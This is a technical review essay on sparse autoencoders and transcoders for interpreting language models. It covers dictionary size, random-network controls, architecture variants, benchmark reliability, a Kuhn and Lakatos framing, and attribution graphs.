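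Eight dictionaries trained on GPT-2 ranged in size from 768 to 98,304 latents. Latents from a larger dictionary that had a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every latent in a smaller one tended to improve the reconstruction when added to the smaller one. By this criterion, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary were new compared with the smallest. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", for which the smallest dictionary had no similar latent.

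Other latents in the larger dictionaries each resembled several latents in a smaller one, which suggested that they were combinations, like the blue square. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. It represented each direction as a sum of about four of its 2,304 "meta-latents". The latent for Albert Einstein split into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. A language model given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents could pick the latent's own description from five options 73% of the time.

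They conclude that no dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features. The evidence for incompleteness is strong, since the new latents improve the reconstruction, but the evidence that large dictionaries contain combinations is weaker. The meta-latents accounted for only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and the remaining 45% may include much of what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. A model could also have an indivisible Einstein feature whose direction overlaps with those of related features, as "December" overlapped with "Christmas" in the network that Prieto and colleagues trained.

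### Random networks and random directions

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends testing methods for interpreting neural networks in the same way, by applying them to systems that cannot contain what the methods are supposed to find.

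Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used the trained models, the same models before any training, and versions in which they had replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread. As a control, they fed a trained model new random noise in place of each token, so that no token had a consistent representation. They reported the experiments in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, a revised version of *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*.

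A language model then described 100 latents from each autoencoder and used the descriptions to judge which tokens activated each latent. In the larger models, random and trained networks scored about the same, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random networks did somewhat worse, which agrees with what Bricken and colleagues had found in their one-layer transformer.

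Latents from random networks each tended to respond to just one or a few tokens, while those from later layers of trained networks responded to a wider variety, as one would expect if they represented more abstract things. A random network still gives the same word a similar vector each time, so an autoencoder can learn a latent for that word, and a latent for a single word is very easy to describe.

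Korznikov and colleagues used a trained model, Gemma 2 2B, and made the autoencoder partly random instead. They trained three kinds of dictionary, each with 73,728 latents. The first had random, fixed decoder directions, and the second had random, fixed encoder directions. In the third, the decoder directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points. The third kind came close to ordinary dictionaries on every measure. In one comparison, it explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the ordinary dictionary. Its latents scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90, and it did as well or better at editing one fact about a city without changing others.

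However, directions of the third kind are much less random than they sound. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a component of length 0.6 in any perpendicular direction, so each latent could reach a similarity of about 0.6 to a feature of the model, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random direction in a space with 2,304 dimensions. These dictionaries could therefore have learned a good deal about the model's features.

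The dictionaries with completely fixed parts are a better test, and some measures do distinguish them from ordinary ones. They accounted for only 58 to 60% of the variance, and they scored about 0.6 for editing facts, while ordinary dictionaries scored a little over 0.7. But when Korznikov and colleagues looked for the single latent that best detected a given property, such as the language of a text, fixed random decoder directions did as well as trained ones, at 0.70. With so many latents to choose from, some will correlate with almost any property by chance.

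### What the reconstruction leaves out

To report how much of a model's performance a reconstruction preserves, researchers often use Bricken and colleagues' scale, on which setting the activations to zero counts as 0%. In Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, an autoencoder for GPT-2 XL recovers 97.5% of the loss on this scale. The loss still rose from 2.88 to 3.06, making the correct token about 16% less likely on average. The percentage looks high because setting the residual stream to zero raises the loss to more than 10.

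Comparing the reconstruction with a weaker model is more informative. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes an autoencoder with 16 million latents for OpenAI's GPT-4. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) reports that, with a reconstruction of this kind inserted, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing power. The reconstruction was inserted at a single layer, and describing the whole model would require dictionaries at many layers. Loss falls so slowly with computing power that even a modest increase in loss corresponds to a large factor in computing power, so the figure does not mean that the dictionary missed 90% of what GPT-4 had learned. The figure dates from 2024, but the more flattering comparison with a zeroed baseline is still in use, and Ghosh and colleagues used it to measure reconstruction in October 2026.

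Part of the error is systematic, which makes it more of a concern than random noise would be. Leask and colleagues found that their smallest dictionary had an average squared error of 3.29 on inputs that activated the "make sure" latent it lacked, and 2.70 on other inputs. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Engels, Riggs and Tegmark found that a linear function of the activation vector could predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its length. Larger and smaller dictionaries also had high error on mostly the same texts. Missing features and shrinkage would both cause predictable error of this kind, and a researcher who examined only the latents would miss them.

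### Directions that match but never fire

Even when researchers know the true features, they usually check only whether some decoder direction points the same way as each one. This doesn't test the encoder, which determines whether the latent is active when the feature is present. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested both direction and activity in a toy model that represents 22 features in eight dimensions. In one dictionary, every feature had a latent whose direction matched with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. But for two of the 22 features, the matching latent was never active when the feature was present, so removing it had no effect. In a poorly trained dictionary, this was true of 17 of the 22 matched features.

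Some of these failures follow from the toy model's geometry. When two features point in opposite directions, a latent for one also lies exactly along the other's axis. Bal followed the common practice of ignoring the sign of the similarity, so this latent counted as a match for both features, although the encoder activates it for only one. The latent can't detect the other feature, but subtracting its direction from the activations still raises that feature's output. A score that kept the sign would avoid this mistake. The failures in the poorly trained dictionary instead occurred because other latents were more active than the right one, so TopK did not select it.

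Bal also tested a public dictionary for GPT-2 against 83 concepts. Only seven had a matching latent, and one of those latents was never active when its concept was present. Seven matches are too few to estimate how often this happens. A few of the dictionary's directions were the closest match for dozens of unrelated concepts.

### Useful without being unique

Korznikov and colleagues say their results criticize how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not the autoencoders themselves. If a random network gets a good score, the score is poor evidence that a latent is real, though the latent may still be real. Other measures do distinguish trained networks from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a randomly initialized GPT-2, few latents reappeared from run to run, though many latents still had accurate descriptions. This is good evidence that the trained model's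 stable latents depend on what it has learned.

A dictionary also doesn't need to be unique to be useful. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating it as one practical way to divide up activation space, and Leask and colleagues recommend choosing its size to suit the task. Someone who wants a latent that detects medical advice can test it on labeled examples, and it doesn't matter whether another seed would have produced the same latent. Researchers who need reproducible latents can combine several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues built new dictionaries from the latents that recurred most often across runs, and after brief further training these dictionaries accounted for almost as much variance as ordinary ones.

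Accepting this defence means giving up the complete list of features that Elhage and colleagues had hoped for. If someone searches one dictionary for a dangerous feature and finds nothing, a dictionary trained with another seed or more latents might still contain it. Combining several runs reduces this risk only slowly, since each of the nine dictionaries that Paulo and Belrose compared had thousands of latents that appeared in none of the others.

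## New kinds of sparse autoencoder as puzzle-solving

Between 2024 and 2026, researchers responded to many of these failures by redesigning the autoencoder. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the philosopher Thomas Kuhn called this kind of work normal science, meaning "research firmly based upon one or more past scientific achievements". He later called such an achievement an exemplar, a solved problem that shows a community what its problems and solutions look like. In one of his examples, Galileo learned to see a ball rolling down a slope as a kind of pendulum. The problems still open are puzzles, which scientists assume have solutions, so they blame a failed attempt on the person who made it and not on the theory. An anomaly is a result that conflicts with what scientists expect from the framework. Most anomalies turn into puzzles, but if important ones remain unsolved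 for long enough, scientists begin to doubt the framework.

The toy model could serve as an exemplar because it includes a problem (more features than dimensions), a solution (a set of overlapping directions) and a way to check the solution against known features. Someone who learned the subject from it would see a language model's residual stream as a larger hidden layer of the same kind. If a dictionary missed features, they would conclude that it needed a better design.

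### Shrinkage

As the earlier example showed, the L1 penalty makes latents too small. A latent that should be x comes out as x − λ/2, so small values shrink by the largest proportion. With λ = 1, 10 becomes 9.5, 1 becomes 0.5, and values below 0.5 become 0. Statisticians already knew this effect from the lasso, a regression method with the same penalty.

Interference causes a related problem. Suppose a latent's readout is 2 when its feature is present and 0.4 when other features interfere. As in the toy model, a negative bias removes the false signal but also lowers the correct value. A threshold removes it without this cost:

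| Readout | ReLU | ReLU with a bias of −0.4 | Threshold at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (feature present) | 2 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 0.4 (interference) | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, traced the trouble to the encoder's two jobs, which are to decide which latents are active and to estimate how strongly. They gave each job its own part of the encoder:

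f = [W_gate(h − b_dec) + b_gate > 0] × ReLU(W_mag(h − b_dec) + b_mag).

For each latent, the bracket is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. The sparsity penalty applies only to the gate, so it no longer pulls the values down. A gate that jumps from 0 to 1 provides no gradient, so the penalty acts on the positive part of the gate's readout before the jump. An extra loss term keeps those readouts useful for reconstruction.

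In models with up to 7 billion parameters, Gated autoencoders needed about half as many active latents as ordinary ones for a similar quality of reconstruction. Correcting the shrinkage explains only a small part of this. When the researchers kept the directions of an ordinary autoencoder and learned just a new scale and shift for each latent, the shrinkage disappeared but most of the gap remained. The L1 penalty had apparently distorted the directions too. The evidence that Gated latents were easier to understand is weaker. Raters judged 342 latents on a scale from 0 to 2 without knowing which design each came from. The Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26.

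The Gated encoder uses the same directions for both jobs, which makes it equivalent to an ordinary encoder with a different activation function:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise.

In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) trained the threshold θ of each latent directly and replaced the L1 penalty with λ times the number of active latents. An active latent then adds λ to the loss whatever its value, while setting a latent of value x to zero adds x² in reconstruction error. The latent should therefore keep its full value when x is above √λ and be zero otherwise. With λ = 1, a value of 10 stays at 10 and a value of 0.9 becomes 0.

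The threshold θ is hard to train by gradient descent because the number of active latents changes in steps, so for almost any single input a small change in θ has no effect on that number. But the average loss over many inputs changes smoothly, because raising θ switches off the few latents that were just above it. *Jumping Ahead* estimates the gradient of this average from latents close to the threshold. On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU autoencoders reconstructed activations more accurately than Gated ones at every level of sparsity. They also had more latents active on over 10% of tokens. These latents were harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of a dictionary with 131,000 latents.

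### Control of sparsity, and dead latents

With a sparsity penalty, researchers have to find the right weight λ by trial and error. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* avoids this by using TopK, an idea from 2013. The encoder keeps only the k largest latents, and the loss is just the reconstruction error, ‖h − ĥ‖². To get 32 active latents per token, researchers set k to 32.

The same work addressed dead latents. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents in its experiments stopped activating. Two changes prevented most of this. The encoder starts out as the transpose of the decoder, so each latent initially responds to the direction it writes. An additional loss term trains the dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones miss, which gives them a gradient again. Only 7% of the latents in the 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4 were dead, compared with 65% in the largest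 dictionary that Templeton and colleagues had trained a month earlier. With these changes, the reconstruction error fell roughly as a power law in the number of latents.

TopK assumes that every input has the same number of active features, which the toy model did not assume. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, removed this assumption by choosing the largest latents across a whole batch of tokens. Suppose k is 2 and the batch contains two tokens, one with readouts of 5, 4 and 3 and the other with readouts of 1, 0.5 and 0.2. TopK keeps 5 and 4 for the first token and 1 and 0.5 for the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest overall, so the first token gets three latents and the second gets one. In practice, some tokens used a single latent and others more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison within the batch, which makes the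 encoder a JumpReLU with the same threshold for every latent.

BatchTopK gave lower reconstruction error than TopK on both GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. On Gemma, it also reconstructed activations more accurately than JumpReLU at every sparsity tested, but it preserved the model's predictions better than JumpReLU only at the sparsest setting. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda did not measure interpretability, but they expected it to be about the same as for TopK because the designs are so similar.

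### Absorption

None of these changes removes absorption, in which a specific latent takes over cases that a general latent should also cover. Chanin and colleagues trained a BatchTopK autoencoder on 12 perpendicular features, one of which could occur only with another. Absorption appeared clearly even though the loss had no L1 term, because limiting the number of active latents creates the same incentive as penalizing their values.

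Matryoshka autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, change the incentive. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and required the first m₁ of them to reconstruct the input alone, then the first m₂, and so on up to the whole dictionary. The loss adds up the errors:

‖h − ĥ(first m₁ latents)‖² + ‖h − ĥ(first m₂ latents)‖² + … + ‖h − ĥ(all latents)‖².

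In the earlier example of "animal" and "elephant", elephants make up 1% of inputs and have the activation vector a + e, and absorption reduced the average sparsity penalty by about 0.006λ. Suppose the smallest inner dictionary contains only the "animal" latent. If this latent is active on elephants, it reconstructs a and leaves an error of 1. If it is inactive, as under absorption, the error is 2, so absorption adds 0.01 to the average loss. If we apply the penalty once, to the full dictionary, and ignore shrinkage, absorption lowers the total loss only when λ is above about 1.7. Even without absorption, the inner dictionary has an error of 1 on elephants. Tilting the "animal" latent slightly toward e can reduce this error, and this is the hedging that Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso found to be worse in this design.

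Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues tested the idea on artificial features arranged in a tree. In an ordinary autoencoder, a general latent stopped firing when a more specific one was active, but in the Matryoshka version it kept firing, and the learned directions closely matched the true ones. On Gemma 2 2B, absorption was much lower and reconstruction slightly worse. The researchers concluded that simple changes in training could overcome failures that had seemed fundamental, and perhaps other problems too. Kuhn would have called this puzzle-solving. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explored ways to reduce the redundancy that remained.

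### Stability, behavior and time

Other designs changed what the dictionary can contain or what it has to reproduce. Fel and colleagues (2025) proposed the Archetypal SAE to make dictionaries trained from different random seeds more similar. It requires every decoder direction to be a weighted average of real activation vectors, which ties the directions to the data and reduces the effect of the starting weights. They developed it for image models, where it made the dictionaries considerably more stable.

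A latent can also help to reconstruct activations without affecting what the model does. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* notes that an imperfect reconstruction may leave out the features that matter most for behavior. To address this problem, Braun and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders end to end. Their loss compares the model's predictions before and after the reconstruction replaces the original activations, so an error that doesn't change the predictions does not increase the loss. These autoencoders explained more of the model's performance with fewer active latents. But a reconstruction could lead to the same predictions through different computations in the later layers, so Braun and colleagues also tested a version that penalizes changes in those layers' activations.

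More recent designs deal with the order of tokens in a text. *Priors in Time* (2025) shows that training with BatchTopK amounts to assuming that the latents for different tokens are independent draws from one distribution. The toy model also drew every input independently. But in real text, if one token belongs to a French passage, the next probably does too. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) starts from BatchTopK activations for each token and learns a separate timescale for each feature, which suits a dictionary whose features range from single words to topics lasting for pages.

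### Whether the gains carried over

Researchers compared most of these designs by plotting reconstruction error against the number of active latents. A dictionary could do well on both measures without revealing anything about the model's structure. If it had an unlimited number of latents, it could assign one to every possible activation vector and reconstruct each vector perfectly with only that latent active.

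Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, tested whether progress on this graph brought progress elsewhere. They trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven kinds, mainly on Gemma 2 2B, and scored them on eight measures. Besides reconstruction, automated interpretability and absorption, these were:

- sparse probing, which measures how well one or a few latents detect a known concept
- RAVEL, which tests whether one can change a single fact, for example making the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that people there speak French
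- unlearning, which tests whether one can remove knowledge of a subject such as dangerous biology without harming other knowledge
- spurious correlation removal, which starts with a classifier trained on biased examples, such as one that has learned to use gender to identify professions, and tests whether deleting a few latents removes the bias
- targeted probe perturbation, which tests whether deleting the latents for one class affects only the classifier for that class.

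The original ReLU design reconstructed worst, and every newer design also beat it on absorption, RAVEL and the last two measures in the list. Among the newer designs, however, reconstruction was a poor predictor of performance on the other measures. With fewer than 100 active latents, BatchTopK reconstructed best and Matryoshka came fifth of the seven, but Matryoshka had the best scores on five of the eight measures in the usual range of sparsity.

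Increasing the dictionary from 4,000 to 65,000 latents created the same conflict. It improved reconstruction and made individual latents easier to describe, but for most designs it worsened absorption and made it harder to remove a concept by deleting a few latents. Matryoshka autoencoders got only slightly worse on absorption and generally got better at removing spurious correlations. That advantage did not appear in the much smaller Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents the tested concepts poorly.

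David Chanin, a co-author of *SAEBench*, later tested the measures themselves in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). He scored the same autoencoder repeatedly with different seeds, tracked scores during training, and compared them with the truth on artificial data. Spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, two of the five measures on which Matryoshka had led, did badly. When the tests deleted 500 latents, both scores fell as training went on, which would imply that training makes a dictionary worse. On artificial data, a perfect dictionary of the true features scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of 35 trained autoencoders.

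Chanin also trained four slightly different versions of the Matryoshka design with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores distinguished the versions with confidence, and four of those measured reconstruction. Researchers who make a small improvement may therefore have little evidence of it besides reconstruction scores, although *SAEBench* had found that reconstruction does not reliably predict the other qualities. An enlarged version of sparse probing, with 113 datasets instead of five, was the most reliable alternative.

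### A larger toy model

Matryoshka's lead does not depend only on the faulty measures. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Many of the features belong to hierarchies, and some tend to occur together. They gave the autoencoders only 4,096 latents because dictionaries for real models probably also have fewer latents than features. Matryoshka recovered the features best, although its reconstructions were poor. The pattern held when they varied the depth of the hierarchy and the strength of the correlations.

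The opposite happened with Matching Pursuit, which gave the best reconstructions but matched the true features poorly. This design chooses latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next, so in principle it can handle overlapping features better than a single matrix multiplication. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions, so that the features overlapped more, its reconstructions improved but its recovery of the features got worse. It was using accidental overlaps between directions to reduce the reconstruction error.

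No design came close to full recovery. As detectors of the true features, Matryoshka's latents reached an average F1 score of about 0.88, while classifiers trained with labels on the same activations reached 0.97. Because the linear representation hypothesis is true of their data by construction, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is the autoencoders and their training, not the hypothesis. The experiment is better evidence of a problem with the autoencoders than of the hypothesis being sound. It shows that autoencoders would fail even if the hypothesis were true of language models, so their failures are weak evidence against it. But it cannot show that the hypothesis is true of language models, and both could be at fault.

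### How well the label fits

The work of 2024 looks much like normal science. Gated, TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK all have an encoder and a decoder, differ in an activation function or a term of the loss, and were compared on the same graph. Each improved on its predecessors within months. Researchers also released trained dictionaries for others to use. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope contains JumpReLU dictionaries for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, OpenAI released a set for GPT-2, and *SAEBench* came with its own collection. Chanin and colleagues could search hundreds of public dictionaries for absorption because other people had already trained them.

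Researchers also continued to use the toy model as a pattern for new work. *SynthSAEBench* applies its method at a much larger scale, with artificial features and a known answer. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, describe sparse autoencoders as a hypothesis that researchers verified in a toy setting and then scaled up into a practical tool. They take this path from theory to tool as their exemplar and hope to repeat it with a different theory, based on ideas from statistical physics.

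Earlier work on sparse coding and dictionary learning was an exemplar too. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that sparse autoencoders build directly on decades of this work. The toy model gave researchers a reason to expect hidden features in language models, but much of the method for finding them came from the older field, as did several of the puzzle solutions.

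The later designs fit Kuhn's description less well because they dropped some of the original assumptions and goals. Matryoshka autoencoders make sense only if features form hierarchies, whereas the toy model's features were mostly independent. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* drops the assumption that tokens are independent, and end-to-end training no longer has the reconstruction of activations as its main goal. Kuhn also expected normal scientists to agree on what counts as a solution, but *SAEBench* began from the complaint that researchers in the field were using the wrong standard.

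Researchers also questioned the framework from the start. Engels and colleagues published their work on circular features between the Gated and JumpReLU papers, and in the same months Mendel argued that superposition could not explain how features are arranged. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, who were solving the puzzles themselves, wrote that a faithful, sparse and interpretable description would be useful even if the superposition hypothesis were false. Unlike Kuhn's normal scientists, who take their framework for granted, these researchers accepted that theirs might be wrong. "Puzzle-solving" therefore describes the 2024 work on reconstruction much better than it describes the field as a whole.

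### Progress or patching

Kuhn's terms describe how a community behaves, but they don't settle whether its repairs are good. The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a test for this in *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970). In his account, members of a research programme protect a hard core of assumptions and adjust a belt of auxiliary assumptions when something goes wrong. The adjustments are legitimate, and the programme is progressive, if they predict new facts and some of the predictions come true. If the adjustments only accommodate known results, the programme is degenerating.

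In Lakatos's terms, the hard core here would be the claim that an activation vector is a sum of a few feature directions, and the protective belt would include the activation function, the loss and the dictionary size. *SynthSAEBench* attributes poor feature recovery to the architecture, which protects the core. Lakatos would allow this, but would ask what new predictions follow from the next architecture.

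By this standard, better reconstruction is weak evidence of progress, because the designers were aiming for it and because Matching Pursuit improved reconstruction while recovering features less well. Reduced absorption does not count as a new fact for Matryoshka either, since Matryoshka was designed to reduce it. But if splitting and absorption were the reason larger dictionaries did worse on other tasks, a design that prevents them should stop the decline, and *SAEBench* largely found that Matryoshka did. One of the benchmark's measures later proved unreliable, which weakens the confirmation, but Matryoshka's success on artificial data with known features supports the same explanation.

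Matching Pursuit is a mixed case. Its stronger encoder did not recover features better, as researchers had hoped it would, but the result broadly fits a 2023 warning from Bricken and colleagues that a more powerful algorithm might find features the model itself cannot use. *Sparse but Wrong* is a clearer success because its estimate of the right sparsity for two language models came close to the value at which dictionaries did best on classification tasks not used in the estimate.

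More predictions of this kind, especially ones recorded in advance, would help to distinguish progress from fixes for individual problems. The explanation of absorption implies that a general latent should not activate on cases common enough to have their own latent. Before training a dictionary, researchers could use word frequencies and the dictionary's size to list the words that a "starts with S" latent will miss, and predict which of them a Matryoshka version will recover. If the list were right, the theory would have predicted something new about the dictionary. To learn something new about the language model, researchers would also have to predict how its answers change when they edit those latents.

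## Premise five: knowing the features explains the computation

Even a complete list of features would not show how a model gets from one feature to another. Someone who knew that a model represents "36" and "59" early on and "95" near the end would still have to find out how it adds them. "Toy Models of Superposition" proposes that a network noisily simulates a larger, sparser one, which suggests what an explanation might look like. The larger network would have a neuron for each feature, so its wiring would explain the computation. The task is to reconstruct that larger network.

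### Transcoders

At best, a sparse autoencoder finds the neurons of this imagined network, but not the connections between them. Suppose one autoencoder has a latent for Polish surnames just before an MLP layer, and another, just after the layer, has a latent that also responds to some surnames. The signal between them passes through thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the strength of the connection depends on the rest of the text. Researchers could switch off the first latent on one input and see the second weaken, but they would not learn whether English surnames also activate the second latent, or whether the first can be active without it.

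A transcoder replaces the MLP layer itself. It takes the layer's input x and computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec.

Training minimizes the average of

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ.

A transcoder differs from a sparse autoencoder only in its target, which is the MLP layer's output instead of the layer's input. It does the same job as the MLP layer with many more units, few of which are active at once.

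The direct connection between latents in two layers then has a fixed weight. If dᵢ is the decoder direction of an earlier latent with activity zᵢ, and eⱼ is the encoder direction of a later one, the earlier latent adds zᵢ(dᵢ · eⱼ) to the later one's readout. For example, if dᵢ = (0.6, 0.8) and eⱼ = (1, 0), the weight is 0.6, and an activity of 5 adds 3 to the readout. On another input the activity may be different, but the weight is still 0.6.

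Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, 2024) trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. At a given sparsity, the transcoders preserved the models' predictions at least as well as sparse autoencoders, although the researchers tuned the learning rate only for the transcoders. The transcoders' latents were also about as easy to understand as the autoencoders'. In a blind comparison of 50 latents of each kind, the researchers found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder latents and 38 autoencoder latents.

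They then tried to infer from a latent's connections what it responds to, without reading the text that activates it. One latent in GPT-2 drew on earlier latents for semicolons, surnames, years and opening parentheses. They guessed that it fires on semicolons in citations such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", and that citation turned out to be among the examples that activate it most strongly.

Dunefsky and colleagues also studied how GPT-2 continues "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. In one layer, they kept only the transcoder latents that varied most across 100 such prompts, and then did the same with neurons. With fewer than 24 units, the latents preserved the behavior better than the neurons did. Adding the 24th latent, which raised the scores of all years about equally, made the result much worse. Variation is a crude way to choose units, so the test may understate how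 well neurons do. Arora and colleagues later found that the choice of attribution method strongly affected how well neurons compare with latents.

### Attribution graphs

With a separate transcoder for each layer, the same concept can appear many times in a row. When a model had to complete "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", one path consisted of seven successive latents for Copenhagen. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) shortened such chains in *Circuit Tracing* with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its latents reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. (Crosscoders, a related design from Anthropic, have latents that read from and write to several layers.) Training minimizes the reconstruction error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty that levels off for strongly active latents. In one pair of graphs for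 the same prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders.

The researchers trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million latents on a small 18-layer model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they replaced all the small model's MLP layers with the largest transcoder, the resulting model predicted the same next token as the original in about half of the test cases. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest ones.

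For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues can match the original model exactly. They add each layer's reconstruction error back as a fixed term and hold the attention patterns and normalization at their original values. Each latent's readout is then a sum of contributions from earlier latents, input tokens and error terms. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows. There can be millions of arrows, so the researchers prune the graph, typically to a tenth of its nodes, which reduces the behavior it explains by about 20%.

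The graph for "36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku shows two main kinds of path. On one, latents for the rough size of each number lead to a latent for sums around 92. On the other, latents for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a latent for that pair of digits, which activates latents for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95.

The step through the pair of digits is necessary because a latent that only adds one contribution from each number cannot fire for every pair of digits that sums to 5 and no others. Its readouts for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as its readouts for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, since the same four contributions are involved. If the first two readouts are above the latent's threshold, at least one of the other two must be as well, so the latent also fires for a sum of 4 or 6.

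To test the graph, the researchers reversed the sign of groups of latents in Claude itself. When they reversed the latents for a number ending in 6, Claude answered 98. The tens digit did not change, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. But when they reversed the latents for a number ending in 9, Claude answered 91, when by the same reasoning it should have answered 92. The experiment supports the idea that the paths are separate but does not fully explain what happens when one of them fails.

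Addition is an unusually easy case because the researchers could check each latent on all 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100. But when they looked only at ordinary text, they mistook the latent for 6 and 9 for one that responds to sums ending in 5. They expect such mistakes to be worse for a subject like refusals, where nobody can list all the cases.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published were among the successes.

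Error terms are one reason for the failures. They have arrows leading out but none leading in, so a path traced back to one stops there. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitalization. Claude refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not show what led to the refusal. This matters for safety work because unusual inputs are often the ones researchers most want to explain.

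A second gap is that the graphs take the attention patterns as given, so they show what information moved from one token to another but not why. When Claude was asked to choose the year World War II ended, the graph traced its answer "B" to a latent that is active on tokens after "(b)", but did not show how Claude identified 1945 as correct. Further experiments found latents that mark the correct option, and Claude probably uses them to determine where to attend.

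A transcoder may also produce the right outputs through a computation different from the model's. In the Copenhagen example, the separate transcoders showed latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing one another from layer to layer. The cross-layer version doesn't show this reinforcement, even if it happens in the model. To measure such differences, the researchers made the same change in the original model and in its replacement. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore better treated as hypotheses to test.

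In May 2025 Anthropic released *circuit-tracer*, a library that applies the method to open models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). It computes a graph for a chosen prompt and lets the user test the graph by changing the values of latents. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such results, hosts replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. Attribution graphs do not require transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues had already built some from neurons, which scored worse than transcoder latents in 2025, but by 2026 the results on neuron circuits had made neurons a serious alternative.

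### Interference weights

An attribution graph explains one output on one prompt. Showing that a model never does something requires a description that holds for all inputs. Transcoders seem to provide one, since the direct weight between two latents is the same for every input, but most of these weights may be meaningless.

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) uses the 2022 toy model to show why. The model's output is ReLU(WᵀWx + b), so it can also be seen as a network meant to connect each feature to itself. Ideally, the matrix of connections would have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. But when five features form a pentagon, with directions of length 1, WᵀW also connects each feature to its two neighbors with weight 0.31 and to the other two with weight −0.81. The task doesn't require these connections, which exist because the directions overlap.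 The paper calls them interference weights.

The same thing happens between the latents of a language model, because they all share one residual stream. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a latent that makes the 18-layer model output the name of a game, many led to latents with no clear relation to games. This does little harm on any one prompt, because most latents are inactive. Olah and colleagues write that avoiding interference weights was their main reason for studying single prompts.

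Removing the small weights does not reliably separate real weights from interference weights, because the two overlap in size. A more reliable test is to delete a connection and see whether the loss rises, but 30 million latents form about 450 trillion pairs, far too many to test individually. Training a second model helps reveal the problem but does not solve it. In the toy experiments, real weights were large in both models, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

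Ameisen and colleagues multiplied each weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two latents it connects are active together. This removed many of the game latent's puzzling connections. But if one latent reliably switches another off, the two are never active together, and this method discards the connection between them. A latent that prevents a harmful answer could work this way. The method also gave high scores to some connections with extremely small weights, so it did more than remove noise.

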